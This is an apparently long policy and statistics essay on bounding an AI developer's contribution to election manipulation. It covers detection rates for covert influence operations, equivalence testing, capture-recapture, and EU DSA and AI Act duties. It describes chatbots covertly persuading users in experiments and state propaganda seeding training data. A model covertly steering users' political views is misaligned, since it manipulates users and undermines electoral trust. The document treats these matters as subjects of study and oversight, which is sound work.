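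Yet 1,000 votes can decide an election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost 6 million. If the 1,000 voters all switched from one leading candidate to the other, the gap would change by 2,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and adds it to the other.

The 2-point shift is close to what Lin and colleagues measured for American votes, and their cautious estimate is that a quarter of the shift lasted. Both figures come from people researchers paid to hold a conversation, so the example probably overstates the operation's effect. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

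| Assumption changed | Votes moved | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.02% |
| Only 1 in 10 of the voters reached reads the posts | 100 | 0.002% |
| 14% of the shift lasts, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found after five to ten months | 560 | 0.011% |
| The operation reaches 2 million voters | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Posts written by people would have caused a shift of 1.5 points anyway | 250 | 0.005% |

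The last row gives the model's marginal contribution, and the other rows give the effect of the whole operation. A developer using this kind of calculation needs evidence for each number, and the evidence is usually weakest for how many voters gave the content their attention. Multiplying a view count by an effect measured in an experiment with paid participants would almost certainly greatly overestimate the effect.

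### What it means when a study finds nothing

A study can fail to find an effect because there is none or because the study was too small to find it. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A study with 20% power will miss a real effect of that size four times out of five.

Lin and colleagues simulated follow-up surveys in which the AI had a real effect that had partly faded. A simple comparison between the groups at follow-up found a significant effect in only 41% of the simulations. In the actual follow-up, most such comparisons found no significant effect, even though the estimated effects were about as large as the researchers expected. They also used a more powerful method, which measures how much of each person's immediate change remained later, and found lasting effects. But that method assumes that nothing else caused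 the same people to change in the same direction both times.

The imaginary referendum on basic income has the same problem. Hidden persuasion shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. An experiment that imprecise would detect a true effect of 1 point only about 11% of the time with the usual two-sided test. The result is compatible with no effect and with one large enough to decide many elections, but not with anything close to the 21-point effect of the open conversation.

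A null result is evidence against effects larger than the top of its confidence interval. Eady and colleagues' study makes it unlikely that the Russian accounts caused a very large swing among the people who saw them. With about 1,500 respondents, it couldn't have detected a swing of a fraction of a percentage point.

The invented operation has a lasting effect of half a percentage point among the voters it reached. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups. That is more than 300,000 in all, which is more people than the operation reached. Asking participants about their views beforehand would reduce the number needed, but the experiment would still have to be far larger than any of the experiments on voters described here. If a developer cites a study that found no effect, readers should ask how large an effect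 the study could have missed.

### Harms that persuasion studies don't measure

The experiments and the election reviews agree fairly well that AI content has rarely, if ever, changed large numbers of votes. Critics who still think the harm is serious often mean other kinds of damage, which could be large even if nobody changed their vote.

One of these harms is a loss of trust. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, says that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation about elections, and that part of this is related to AI. Norden also says that the US president and his administration repeat many falsehoods about elections, so AI's part in the loss of trust would be hard to isolate even with good data.

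A randomised experiment can miss harm that spreads beyond the people who are shown AI-made content. If fake videos made everyone a little less willing to believe any video, the experiment would find no difference between its groups. This problem, called interference, also distorts comparisons between chatbot users and non-users.

Researchers can test parts of the problem with experiments. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found that politicians could win back some support by falsely dismissing a true scandal as misinformation, a benefit called the liar's dividend. The tactic worked when people had only read about the scandal, but largely failed when they had seen a video of it. Convincing fake videos might make it work better against real ones, since a politician could more plausibly claim that a real recording was fake.

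Harassment is easier to document because it has identifiable victims. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, reported finding sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. A survey of voters would miss most of this harm, because a candidate who withdraws from a race or never enters it changes voters' options without changing anyone's opinion. To estimate the size of that effect, researchers would have to interview people who considered running and decided not to, and even then most would have more than one reason.

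State propaganda can apparently also change what chatbots say, slowly and without any instruction from the developer, through the text they learn from. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some researchers suspect it aimed to get pro-Russian claims into chatbots' training data and answers. The paper also cites a 2026 study in Nature which found that language models rate governments more favourably when asked in the languages of countries with tighter control of the media.

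An eight-week experiment can't measure the effect of getting slightly slanted answers for ten years. It is somewhat reassuring that eight weeks of hidden persuasion about basic income had very little effect, and that the weekly surveys showed no clear sign of the effect growing. But those users could still read everything else on the subject, and most of what they read had no such slant. If several leading chatbots became slanted in the same direction, researchers would have no unaffected group left for comparison.

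The evidence is stronger for some of these harms than for others. Harassment has identifiable victims, although nobody knows how many candidates it has driven out. The effect of AI on trust is plausible but mostly unmeasured, and the slow influence of slanted answers is even more speculative. A developer can fairly cite the persuasion experiments to dispute a claim that its model decided a landslide election, but those experiments don't measure the harm to a candidate who found a fake sexual video of herself online.

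## How small a contribution can the evidence rule out?

In an ordinary hypothesis test, researchers assume there is no effect and reject that assumption only if their data clearly contradict it. This suits a developer that would rather not find harm, because small or careless studies rarely produce such data.

Equivalence testing removes this advantage by reversing the assumption. The researcher starts by assuming that the effect is larger than a stated limit, and needs good data to reject that assumption (Lakens, 2016). The tutorial *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* describes the usual procedure, which combines a test against effects above an upper limit with a test against effects below a lower one. A developer needs only the first test, because a reduction in manipulation would not count against its model. The developer passes if the upper bound on the harm is below the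 limit.

The choice of limit can decide the result. In the basic income experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of hidden persuasion on the imaginary vote ran from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. These data would show that the effect was acceptably small if the limit were 5 points, but not if it were 3. Someone other than the developer therefore has to fix the limit before the results are in, so that the developer can't see that the interval ends at 3.7 and then propose a limit of 4.

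### Wastewater and diabetes drugs

Some regulators already presume harm in this way. The EPA (2024) describes the Test of Significant Toxicity, in which the regulator presumes that wastewater is toxic until the discharger's data reject that hypothesis. In tests of long-term effects, organisms in the wastewater have to do at least 75% as well as organisms in clean water.

In an invented example, animals in clean water average 20 offspring, which puts the limit at 15, and animals in the wastewater average 18. If the typical error of that comparison is 0.8 offspring, the discharger passes easily. If the laboratory's results are erratic enough to raise the typical error to 6, the discharger fails, although the averages are the same. The EPA considers this an advantage, because a discharger with harmless wastewater benefits from producing better data. It also says nobody should choose the statistical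 method after testing has begun.

*EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)* objects that the method increases the risk of false violations when the organisms naturally vary a lot. The objection is stronger for elections, because voters differ in many more ways than laboratory animals do. A developer whose model did no harm could fail the test because nobody can measure changes in votes precisely enough.

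The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used two limits for new diabetes drugs, which it feared might cause heart attacks and strokes. Under the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a company was to compare how often these events occurred with and without its drug. The upper bound on the ratio had to be below 1.8 before approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to bring the bound below 1.3. The FDA added that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8.

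The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the requirement after none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of heart problems caused by blocked blood flow, and some had found that the drugs reduced cardiovascular risk. An AI regulator could similarly set a loose limit for a model's release and a tighter one for the next election, and drop both if studies kept finding no increase in harm. But an AI developer has to count something that people are trying to hide, whereas drug companies can assign a drug at random and count heart attacks.

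### Random samples that find nothing

An auditor who finds no misuse in a random sample can still calculate an upper bound on its prevalence. If the prevalence is p, the chance that n sampled items include no misuse is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, works for samples of more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a certain complication can conclude only that the risk is probably below 3%.

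The rule is much less useful for rare misuse. Suppose a developer with 50 million accounts reviews a random 3,000 and finds no covert operators. The upper bound is 1 in 1,000, which still allows 50,000 covert accounts. To bring the bound down to 50 accounts, the developer would have to review 3 million.

Covert posts are also clustered, but the rule assumes that each item is drawn independently. An auditor might choose 30 accounts at random and read 100 posts from each. If every account is either entirely covert or entirely honest, those 3,000 posts are no more informative than 30 independent draws, and the upper bound is nearly 10% instead of 0.1%. Similarly, samples from a quiet week are weak evidence about the last few days before a vote.

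The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise misuse when they see it. If they recognise only half of the covert accounts, the bound doubles to 6/n. If an operator looks exactly like an ordinary customer, reviewing more accounts doesn't help.

Vets have worked on all of these problems, because countries want to show that their livestock are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) point out in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal. Instead, a country assumes that the disease is present at a chosen low level, called the design prevalence, and calculates the probability that its testing would have missed it. It has to state in advance what counts as a case and which animals and period the claim covers. A developer's claim about covert operations would need the same details.

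The EU's design prevalence for scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats, is 0.1%. In *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, Di Piazza, Ru and colleagues (2024) assessed for the EU's food safety agency whether Slovenia had tested enough animals. Animals found dead on farms, for example, are more likely to have scrapie than those slaughtered for food. To allow for such differences between groups, the assessors used results from more than 5 million animals tested across the EU, of which 6,734 had the disease.

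Developers search selectively too, starting with accounts that look suspicious. But nobody has comparable data on how much more likely those accounts are to be covert, so a developer can't correct for its selective search in the same way and needs to estimate its detection rate instead.

### Five operations found, and how many missed?

Physicists often use instruments that record only a fraction of the particles they are looking for. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), part of a physics reference work, lists the 95% upper bound on the expected number of recorded events for each number observed. The bound is 3.00 if they observe none, as in the rule of three, and 10.51 if they observe five. Dividing this bound by the detection rate gives a bound on all the events that took place, recorded or not.

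The table applies this to an invented developer that has looked for covert operations using its model during one election.

| Operations found | Upper bound if the detection rate is 30% | Upper bound if the detection rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 / 0.30 = 10 | 3.00 / 0.05 = 60 |
| Five | 10.51 / 0.30 ≈ 35 | 10.51 / 0.05 ≈ 210 |

Suppose a regulator set the limit at 40 operations. A developer that found five operations with a detection rate of 30% would pass, while one that found none with a detection rate of 5% would fail. Finding no operations can therefore be weaker evidence of a small contribution than finding five.

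The conclusion depends on the detection rate, which developers rarely publish. Even with that rate, nobody could apply this calculation to Anthropic's nine influence cases, because they are a selection, not a full count.

The calculation also assumes that investigators are equally likely to catch each operation, that catching one doesn't lead them to another, and that every operation they report is real. It is slightly cautious because it allows for chance in both how many operations take place and how many the investigators catch. If they find none, treating the number that take place as fixed lowers the bounds from 10 and 60 to 8 and 58.

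Subtracting expected false alarms can make a bound misleadingly low. Suppose a developer's investigators wrongly report three honest campaigns in an average year, but this year they report nothing. Subtracting the three expected false alarms from the bound of 3.00 leaves zero, which would mean that nobody ran an operation. But the bound reached zero only because there were fewer false alarms than usual. Particle physicists have the same problem when they search for new particles, and they often use a method called CLs to keep an unusually low count from ruling out something their instruments could hardly have detected. Here, CLs would keep the bound at 3.00, or 10 operations at a detection rate of 30%.

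*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to relying on upper bounds when nobody has observed a case. It argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means stating what one already knows about the risk and combining that with the data. Cautious bounds can also exaggerate the result when they are multiplied together. If a developer multiplied 95% upper bounds on the number of operations, the voters each one reached, and the share of those voters whose votes changed, the answer would probably be far higher than anyone believed.

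This is good advice for a surgeon, but the developer and its critics are likely to disagree about the prior knowledge they would have to state. Even standard ways of representing ignorance give different bounds. After a search that finds nothing, one gives a bound of 3.00 and another gives 1.92. At a detection rate of 30%, those bounds correspond to 10 operations and about 6.

### Planting test operations

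The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to stage some operations without warning the investigators and count how many they catch. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes a similar test of social media platforms, conducted for a NATO-accredited research centre between September and November 2025. The researchers published 126 posts from 28 fake accounts and paid sellers to supply likes, comments, shares and views. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered this engagement and checked five weeks later how many had disappeared.

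| Platform | Share of identified fake accounts removed |
|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% |
| X | 82% |
| YouTube | 55% |
| Bluesky | 55% |
| Facebook | 39% |
| Instagram | 22% |
| TikTok | 4% |
| Average | 50.4% |

These figures only approximate detection rates, since a platform can detect an account and leave it up, or remove it for some other offence. They are still much more informative than a platform's own total of removed accounts, which has no denominator. The average was only 13% in the 2024 test, so a detection rate can go badly out of date within about a year.

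A platform's response to a tip is also weak evidence of what it finds without help. When the researchers showed TikTok a sample of the posts, it removed the fake activity on those posts but left the activity on the others. Similarly, a developer that told its investigators about a staged operation could get a result that overstates what they would find on their own.

A real political operation might be harder to catch than the purchased engagement. The sellers used the same accounts for other customers, which gave platforms more chances to notice them, and the researchers avoided political content. In an earlier study, *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), bots posted text by GPT-4 on all eight platforms tested, so an operator who needs only a few accounts may have little trouble getting started.

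The scrapie assessment shows how much a test's realism can affect the measured detection rate. In the EU's laboratory evaluations, the approved tests caught 99.6% of infected samples, but field studies of infected goats suggest that the figure could be as low as 50%. A developer's staged operations might likewise be too easy to catch, particularly if its own staff design them around tactics they already know. Outsiders would probably design better tests, but they too would have to keep the staged posts away from real voters, which makes it hard to test whether investigators can follow an operation onto other platforms.

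Even a realistic test gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate unless it is large. If investigators catch 6 of 20 staged operations, the estimated rate is 30%, but a true rate as low as 14% is still plausible at the 95% level. For a developer that had found five real operations, using 14% instead of 30% would raise the upper bound from 35 operations to about 75. If the investigators caught 60 of 200, the lowest plausible rate would be nearly 25%, and the upper bound would be about 43.

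A developer could try to avoid the expense by testing its methods on real operations that are already known. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) judges its method by how many accounts it finds from campaigns that Twitter had identified. This is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't measure how many campaigns Twitter missed. A new method that misses the same kinds of operations as Twitter's can still do well on the test.

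Polio surveillance has an easier way to check whether it would detect cases. Doctors look for polio by investigating sudden paralysis in children, which also has other causes, so a country that reports no paralysis at all has probably stopped looking. According to *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication*, surveillance counts as sensitive enough only if it finds at least two cases of non-polio paralysis a year per 100,000 children under 15, and if laboratories get good samples from at least 80% of the cases. In 2024, 25 of the 28 countries at high risk met the national targets.

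A developer could test its investigators in the same way by checking whether they find covert marketing, which often looks much like political manipulation. If they found no networks of fake customer reviews, their failure to find political operations would be little evidence that none existed. But nobody has established a normal rate for fake marketing networks, whereas doctors know roughly how common other kinds of paralysis are.

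### Comparing two teams' lists

A developer can also estimate how many real operations it missed by comparing those that two teams find separately. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks.

In an invented example, team A finds 20 operations and team B finds 15, with 6 on both lists. Team A found 6 of team B's 15, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all operations, its 20 operations imply a total of 50:

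total = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together, the teams know of 29 different operations, so both would have missed about 21. This estimate is rough because only six operations are known to both teams. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version of the formula that corrects for small numbers. Here it would give a total of 47, with a margin of error of about ±20.

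Capture-recapture can expose very poor detection. In the Marche region of Italy, routine telephone surveillance found 0.54 cases of sudden paralysis per 100,000 children a year. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* compared these cases with hospital records and estimated the true rate at 3.84, so the telephone system was finding only about 14% of cases.

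Researchers have also used the method on fraud, though apparently not yet on influence operations. In *Fishing for phishes*, Weaver and Collins (2007) applied it to two large lists of phishing sites, fake websites that steal passwords. Because one scammer may use many web addresses, Weaver and Collins grouped similar attempts into scams before estimating the total. An auditor of influence operations would also have to group accounts, or the Bangladeshi user with 29 Claude accounts could count as 29 operations.

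Matching the two lists is difficult when developers use different names for the same group. If an auditor fails to recognise that an operation appears on both lists, the overlap will be too small and the estimated total too high. Both teams must also be able to find the same operations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists would be unsuitable because each company sees only its own users. Two separate teams within one company would be better.

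#### Shared tips and conspicuous cases

The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to appear on the other. Developers and platforms regularly break this assumption by sharing leads. Suppose team A tells team B about four operations that B would otherwise have missed. B's list grows from 15 to 19 and the overlap from 6 to 10, so the estimated total falls from 50 (20 × 15 / 6) to 38 (20 × 19 / 10). The number of operations hasn't changed, but the teams now seem to have missed fewer of them.

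Public health researchers have the same trouble with linked sources. In a Belgian study of Legionnaires' disease, the laboratories that supplied the second list of cases were also legally required to report cases to the first. The researchers warned that this would make the estimated total too low, so the reporting system would look more complete than it was.

Teams can make the same mistake without talking to each other. In another invented example, there are 100 operations, 20 conspicuous and 80 careful. Each team independently catches 80% of the conspicuous operations and 5% of the careful ones, so it finds 16 + 4 = 20. On average, about 13 operations appear on both lists, nearly all of them conspicuous. The formula then gives a total of 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31, when the true total is 100. Each team would appear to have found 65% of the operations, although it found only 20%.

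Weaver and Collins noted a similar problem with phishing, because reports may over-represent certain kinds of scam. Both errors favour the developer, because underestimating the total makes its detection rate look high. The estimate could instead be too high if one team concentrates on Russia and the other on China, because their findings will then overlap unusually little. But investigators trained on the same published cases are more likely to look for the same things.

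A third list can help, because researchers need it to test whether the other two are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources for this reason. *Capture–Recapture Method for Estimating Annual Incidence of Imported Dengue, France, 2007–2010* first measured how much more likely one surveillance system was to report a case that another had also reported. Three teams could measure the effect of shared tips in the same way. They still couldn't count operations that none of them had any chance of finding, so a developer should treat the capture-recapture estimate as a minimum and compare it with the results of planted tests.

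### What a count of operations cannot settle

One operation may cause most of the harm, so a bound on the number of operations doesn't bound the harm. If 34 operations each reach 1,000 voters and a 35th reaches 500,000, a developer could find the 34 smaller ones and still miss 94% of the voters reached. The developer could stage large operations to test whether its investigators are better at catching them, but staging one that reached 500,000 real voters would mean running an actual influence operation.

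Estimating each operation's influence would be better than counting operations, but research on this is still at an early stage. According to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026), most work has been on detecting coordinated accounts, and how much they influence the spread of information is "largely unexplored". *Paths to Influence* (2023) suggests simulating how prominent an idea would have been without the operation, but notes that the available data come mostly from the platforms, which choose what to release, and that detailed figures on what people viewed are rare.

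A developer has no usage records for copies of an open-weight model, so its detection rate from those records is zero. As the detection rate approaches zero, the upper bound on the model's contribution grows without limit. Public posts can provide some evidence about these copies, but only if an auditor can recognise the model's text. A developer that releases both a chatbot and an open-weight model could therefore calculate a useful bound for the chatbot but have none for copies of the open-weight model.

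Marginal contribution also depends on what operators would have used instead, which no count can reveal.

### Reporting the best and worst cases

A developer can deal with such unknowns by calculating its bound under each plausible assumption and publishing all the results. Di Piazza and colleagues did this for Slovenia because they didn't know how well the scrapie tests worked on farms. If the tests caught at least 90% of infected animals, Slovenia had tested enough in every year from 2016 to 2023. If they caught only 80%, it had tested enough in three of those years. The assessors reached no favourable conclusion for lower rates. Using only the laboratory figure of 99.6% would have hidden how much the verdict depended on the tests' accuracy in the field.

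The next table does the same for the hypothetical developer that found five operations. Assuming that all operations are equally harmful, it shows the developer's marginal contribution as the number of operations that would cause the same amount of harm.

| What operators would have done without the model | Upper bound if the detection rate is 30% | Upper bound if the detection rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
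| Just as much harm with another tool | 0 | 0 |
| Half as much harm | 18 | 105 |
| No harm | 35 | 210 |

The same evidence supports any bound from zero to 210. The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance, such as how many operations the investigators caught. It doesn't account for the choice of row or column, so a developer that published only the zero would be presenting an assumption as a measurement. Converting these figures into votes would also require assuming how many votes each operation changes, which is uncertain.

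But a regulator can sometimes decide even when the range is wide. If its limit is 40, the developer passes in every row with a detection rate of 30%, so nobody needs to settle what operators would have done without the model. With a detection rate of 5%, the developer passes only if operators would have done at least 81% as much harm with another tool. That would be very difficult to show, so the developer would do better to improve its investigations and test them again. A detection rate of 27% would be enough to pass even if every operator would have given up without the model.

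## What does the law already require developers to show?

The EU's main law on online platforms is the Digital Services Act, and on 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under it. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service to be subject to the Act's strictest rules. Those rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function.

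The rules include a duty to assess effects on elections, so OpenAI will soon have to assess in writing a harm that it mostly can't observe. But neither the Act nor the main EU and American laws on AI require OpenAI to prove that the harm is small.

### From assessment to publication

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers systemic risks. It doesn't define the term but lists several kinds, including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). Under Article 34 of the Act, a risk can come from a service's design, its related systems or the way people use it. A covert operator's misuse of a service therefore counts, even if the service works as the company intended.

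| Article | What OpenAI must do | What this could reveal about its contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess the risks at least once a year, and before adding any feature likely to affect them critically | How OpenAI itself judges the risk to elections |
| 35 | Take measures to reduce the risks | Which safeguards it chose, and why it thinks they work |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Whether an outsider accepts its account |
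| 40 | Give data to regulators and to researchers they have vetted | Usage records that it could otherwise keep private |
| 42 | Publish the assessment, the measures and the audit report | Most of the above, without confidential details |

The Act sets a standard of care. It requires OpenAI to be "diligent" in assessing the risks, and the assessment must be specific to ChatGPT and proportionate to the risks' severity and probability. OpenAI's safeguards must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The Act does not set a maximum amount of election manipulation or a confidence level. If OpenAI falls short of the standard, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

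Article 40 may be the most useful of these provisions. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. Other researchers have a right only to data that is already public on ChatGPT's interface. That right is valuable on a social network, where posts are public, but ChatGPT conversations are private, so it will probably yield very little about covert operators.

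As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not yet have to file an assessment. It has four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The public will probably wait much longer to see the assessment. The Commission designated the first group of large services in April 2023, and their duties began that August. Their first reports became public in November 2024, about 15 months after the duties began, according to EPD's *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures*. On the same schedule, OpenAI's first assessment would appear around April 2028, a year after France's next presidential election.

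### Does the duty stop at search?

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because searching the web is only one of the ways it responds to a prompt. The Act may therefore cover only part of a conversation. In an example from *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), the Act should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for.

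OpenAI's statement to PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service" under the Act fits the narrow reading (*ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*). Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for a wider reading, in which the chat function is one of the "related systems" that Article 34 covers, and note that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The Commission has kept the wider reading open by claiming the power to investigate "any related system" where applicable. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how the Commission applies it, since ChatGPT doesn't work like an ordinary search engine. The Commission had not published the text of its decision by early November.

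Whether OpenAI must assess influence operations depends largely on which reading prevails. On the narrow reading, it would have to examine whether ChatGPT's search gives voters false information, as Google's AI Overview did about James Talarico. It could leave out people who use ChatGPT to write propaganda for other sites, such as a user linked to Rybar who had it write seven posts from a single prompt, because that requires no web search. Such people are the main subject of OpenAI's own threat reports.

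Even on the wide reading, the duty covers only ChatGPT. It does not cover OpenAI's open-weight models or other companies' products that use OpenAI's models through paid access, because those products are separate services. The duty also depends on how many users a service has, which is a poor guide to covert misuse. The European Commission's list of designated services includes neither Claude nor Gemini, although covert operators have used both.

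The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT a platform, like Facebook or TikTok. Platforms have safe harbour, a rule that generally protects a company from liability for what its users upload. Stan argues that the platform label would have implied that a chatbot's answers are someone else's material. That would have been a strange result for a developer's responsibility, since the model writes the answers.

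### The Romanian election

Nobody can yet say how the Commission will judge an AI developer's assessment, but its case against TikTok over Romania shows what evidence it uses. In November 2024 a little-known candidate, Călin Georgescu, unexpectedly led the first round of Romania's presidential election after a campaign that relied heavily on TikTok. Romania's constitutional court annulled the election in December.

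On 5 December 2024, the European Commission ordered TikTok to keep all its information about the risks its service could pose to elections in the EU, according to JURIST's *European Commission orders TikTok to retain information following controversial Romanian election* (2024). The order kept TikTok from deleting evidence before anyone had decided whether to use it. A similar order would be even more useful against an AI developer, which might otherwise delete an operator's prompts before investigators know they matter.

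Twelve days later the Commission opened formal proceedings. The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024) lists the evidence it had considered:

- intelligence reports that the Romanian authorities had declassified;
- reports by third parties;
- TikTok's own risk assessments for 2023 and 2024;
- TikTok's answers to the Commission's questions;
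- internal documents from TikTok.

None of these sources measures how many Romanians changed their votes. The Commission doesn't need that figure, because the case is about whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks from its recommendation system and from political advertising. A regulator can settle that with documents, but nobody has the evidence to prove that the campaign changed the result. The Commission has the burden of proving that TikTok broke the law.

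Internal documents would probably be the most dangerous item on the list for an AI developer. If its staff had found that investigators caught only 1 in 20 test operations, but its official assessment called detection "robust", the Commission could cite the discrepancy against the developer even if it knew nothing about voters.

TikTok later described, in a 2025 report, a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that had posted comments promoting Georgescu and a political party, AUR, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). The figure shows that a large operation took place and that TikTok eventually found it. Like the totals in developers' threat reports, it doesn't measure how many fake accounts TikTok missed or how many voters read the comments.

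Two years after the Romanian election, the Commission's case against TikTok is still open. Fortune (2024) noted at the start that such an investigation has no deadline. By October 2026 Romania had sent the Commission confidential documents (Cojocaru, 2026, *TikTok este anchetat de Comisia Europeană după documentele trimise de România*), and the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence (DailyBusiness.ro, 2026, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*). On 6 November it announced preliminary findings against TikTok, but these concern videos that may harm viewers' mental health (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The findings criticise both TikTok's risk assessment and its safeguards, so the Commission is evidently willing to object to an assessment itself, though it has not yet done so over the Romanian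 election.

#### An online shop's risk assessment

The closest guide to what counts as a poor assessment is the Commission's case against Temu, an online marketplace. In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Temu had underestimated how often its customers came across illegal products. Temu had relied on general industry information instead of data about its own marketplace. The Commission's own test purchases had turned up unsafe toys and electronics. The Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026.

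An AI developer could make the same mistake by citing studies that find little effect from political advertising, without examining its own users. The Commission would have more trouble checking the developer's claim, because an official can buy a toy and test it in a laboratory but has no similar way to obtain covert propaganda. The nearest equivalent would be to stage influence operations and see whether the developer's investigators detect them.

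By early November 2026, the Commission had issued three fines under the Act, against X, Temu and AliExpress, and none concerned an election. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviews the elections in Romania, Germany and Poland in 2024 and 2025 and finds a "sobering picture" of how well the Act protected them. It stresses that the system starts from companies' self-assessments and depends on companies being open about what they find.

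The Act also gives little guidance on how to show that a safeguard works. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* compared platforms' election assessments on four benchmarks, one of which was whether anyone could measure the safeguards' effect. The Commission's election guidelines help a little by recommending that companies review their measures after each election and publish a version of the review. That review would be a natural place for a developer to publish its detection rate, but the guidelines don't require it to.

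### The AI Act and harmful manipulation

The Digital Services Act applies to services with many users, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 also applies to the models behind them. Its strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the models behind the leading chatbots exceed that threshold. Developers of models in this group must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Act's preamble lists negative effects on democratic processes among the systemic risks.

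Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* warns that the duties under the two laws "do not map neatly" onto each other. For elections, the AI Act fills one important gap because it covers a model however people reach it. A developer who releases a model's files still has these duties if the model has systemic risk. But the small models that Olejnik used to produce propaganda on ordinary hardware fall far below the threshold for computing power used in training.

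The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office that it complies with the law in another adequate way. Signatories must assess four risks for every model in the group: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

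The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The manipulation must be aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

This wording fits a chatbot that secretly argues with its users better than it fits most known influence operations, which publish posts and articles. A developer could carefully test how persuasive its model is in conversation and still learn little about an operator who asks it for 50 tweets at a time. The definition covers that operator because it includes deception aimed at large populations, but a developer has some freedom to choose which scenarios to study.

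#### How a signatory assesses the risk

A signatory first describes scenarios in which the harm could occur. It then models the steps from the AI model to the harm, tests the relevant abilities, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares these estimates with the criteria for acceptable risk it set in advance. It sends the AI Office a report, normally before release, that justifies going ahead and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

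This duty is the closest these laws come to requiring a safety case. The developer has to argue that the risk is acceptable and can't simply point to a lack of evidence of harm. But it sets its own criteria, and it may express its estimate in words instead of numbers. If one developer called the risk to elections "low" and another gave a range of votes, a reader couldn't compare the two. Most of the public will never see the full reports, because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

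For harmful manipulation, a developer would have to guess several of the figures in its model because of gaps in the evidence linking a prompt to a vote. The Code doesn't prevent a developer from reporting the best and worst cases under different guesses, but it doesn't prescribe a method for doing so.

After release, signatories must keep collecting information about the risk, for example from users' reports and from monitoring how people use the model. For a developer with usage records, this could mean regularly searching them for covert operations. Signatories must also give independent evaluators access.

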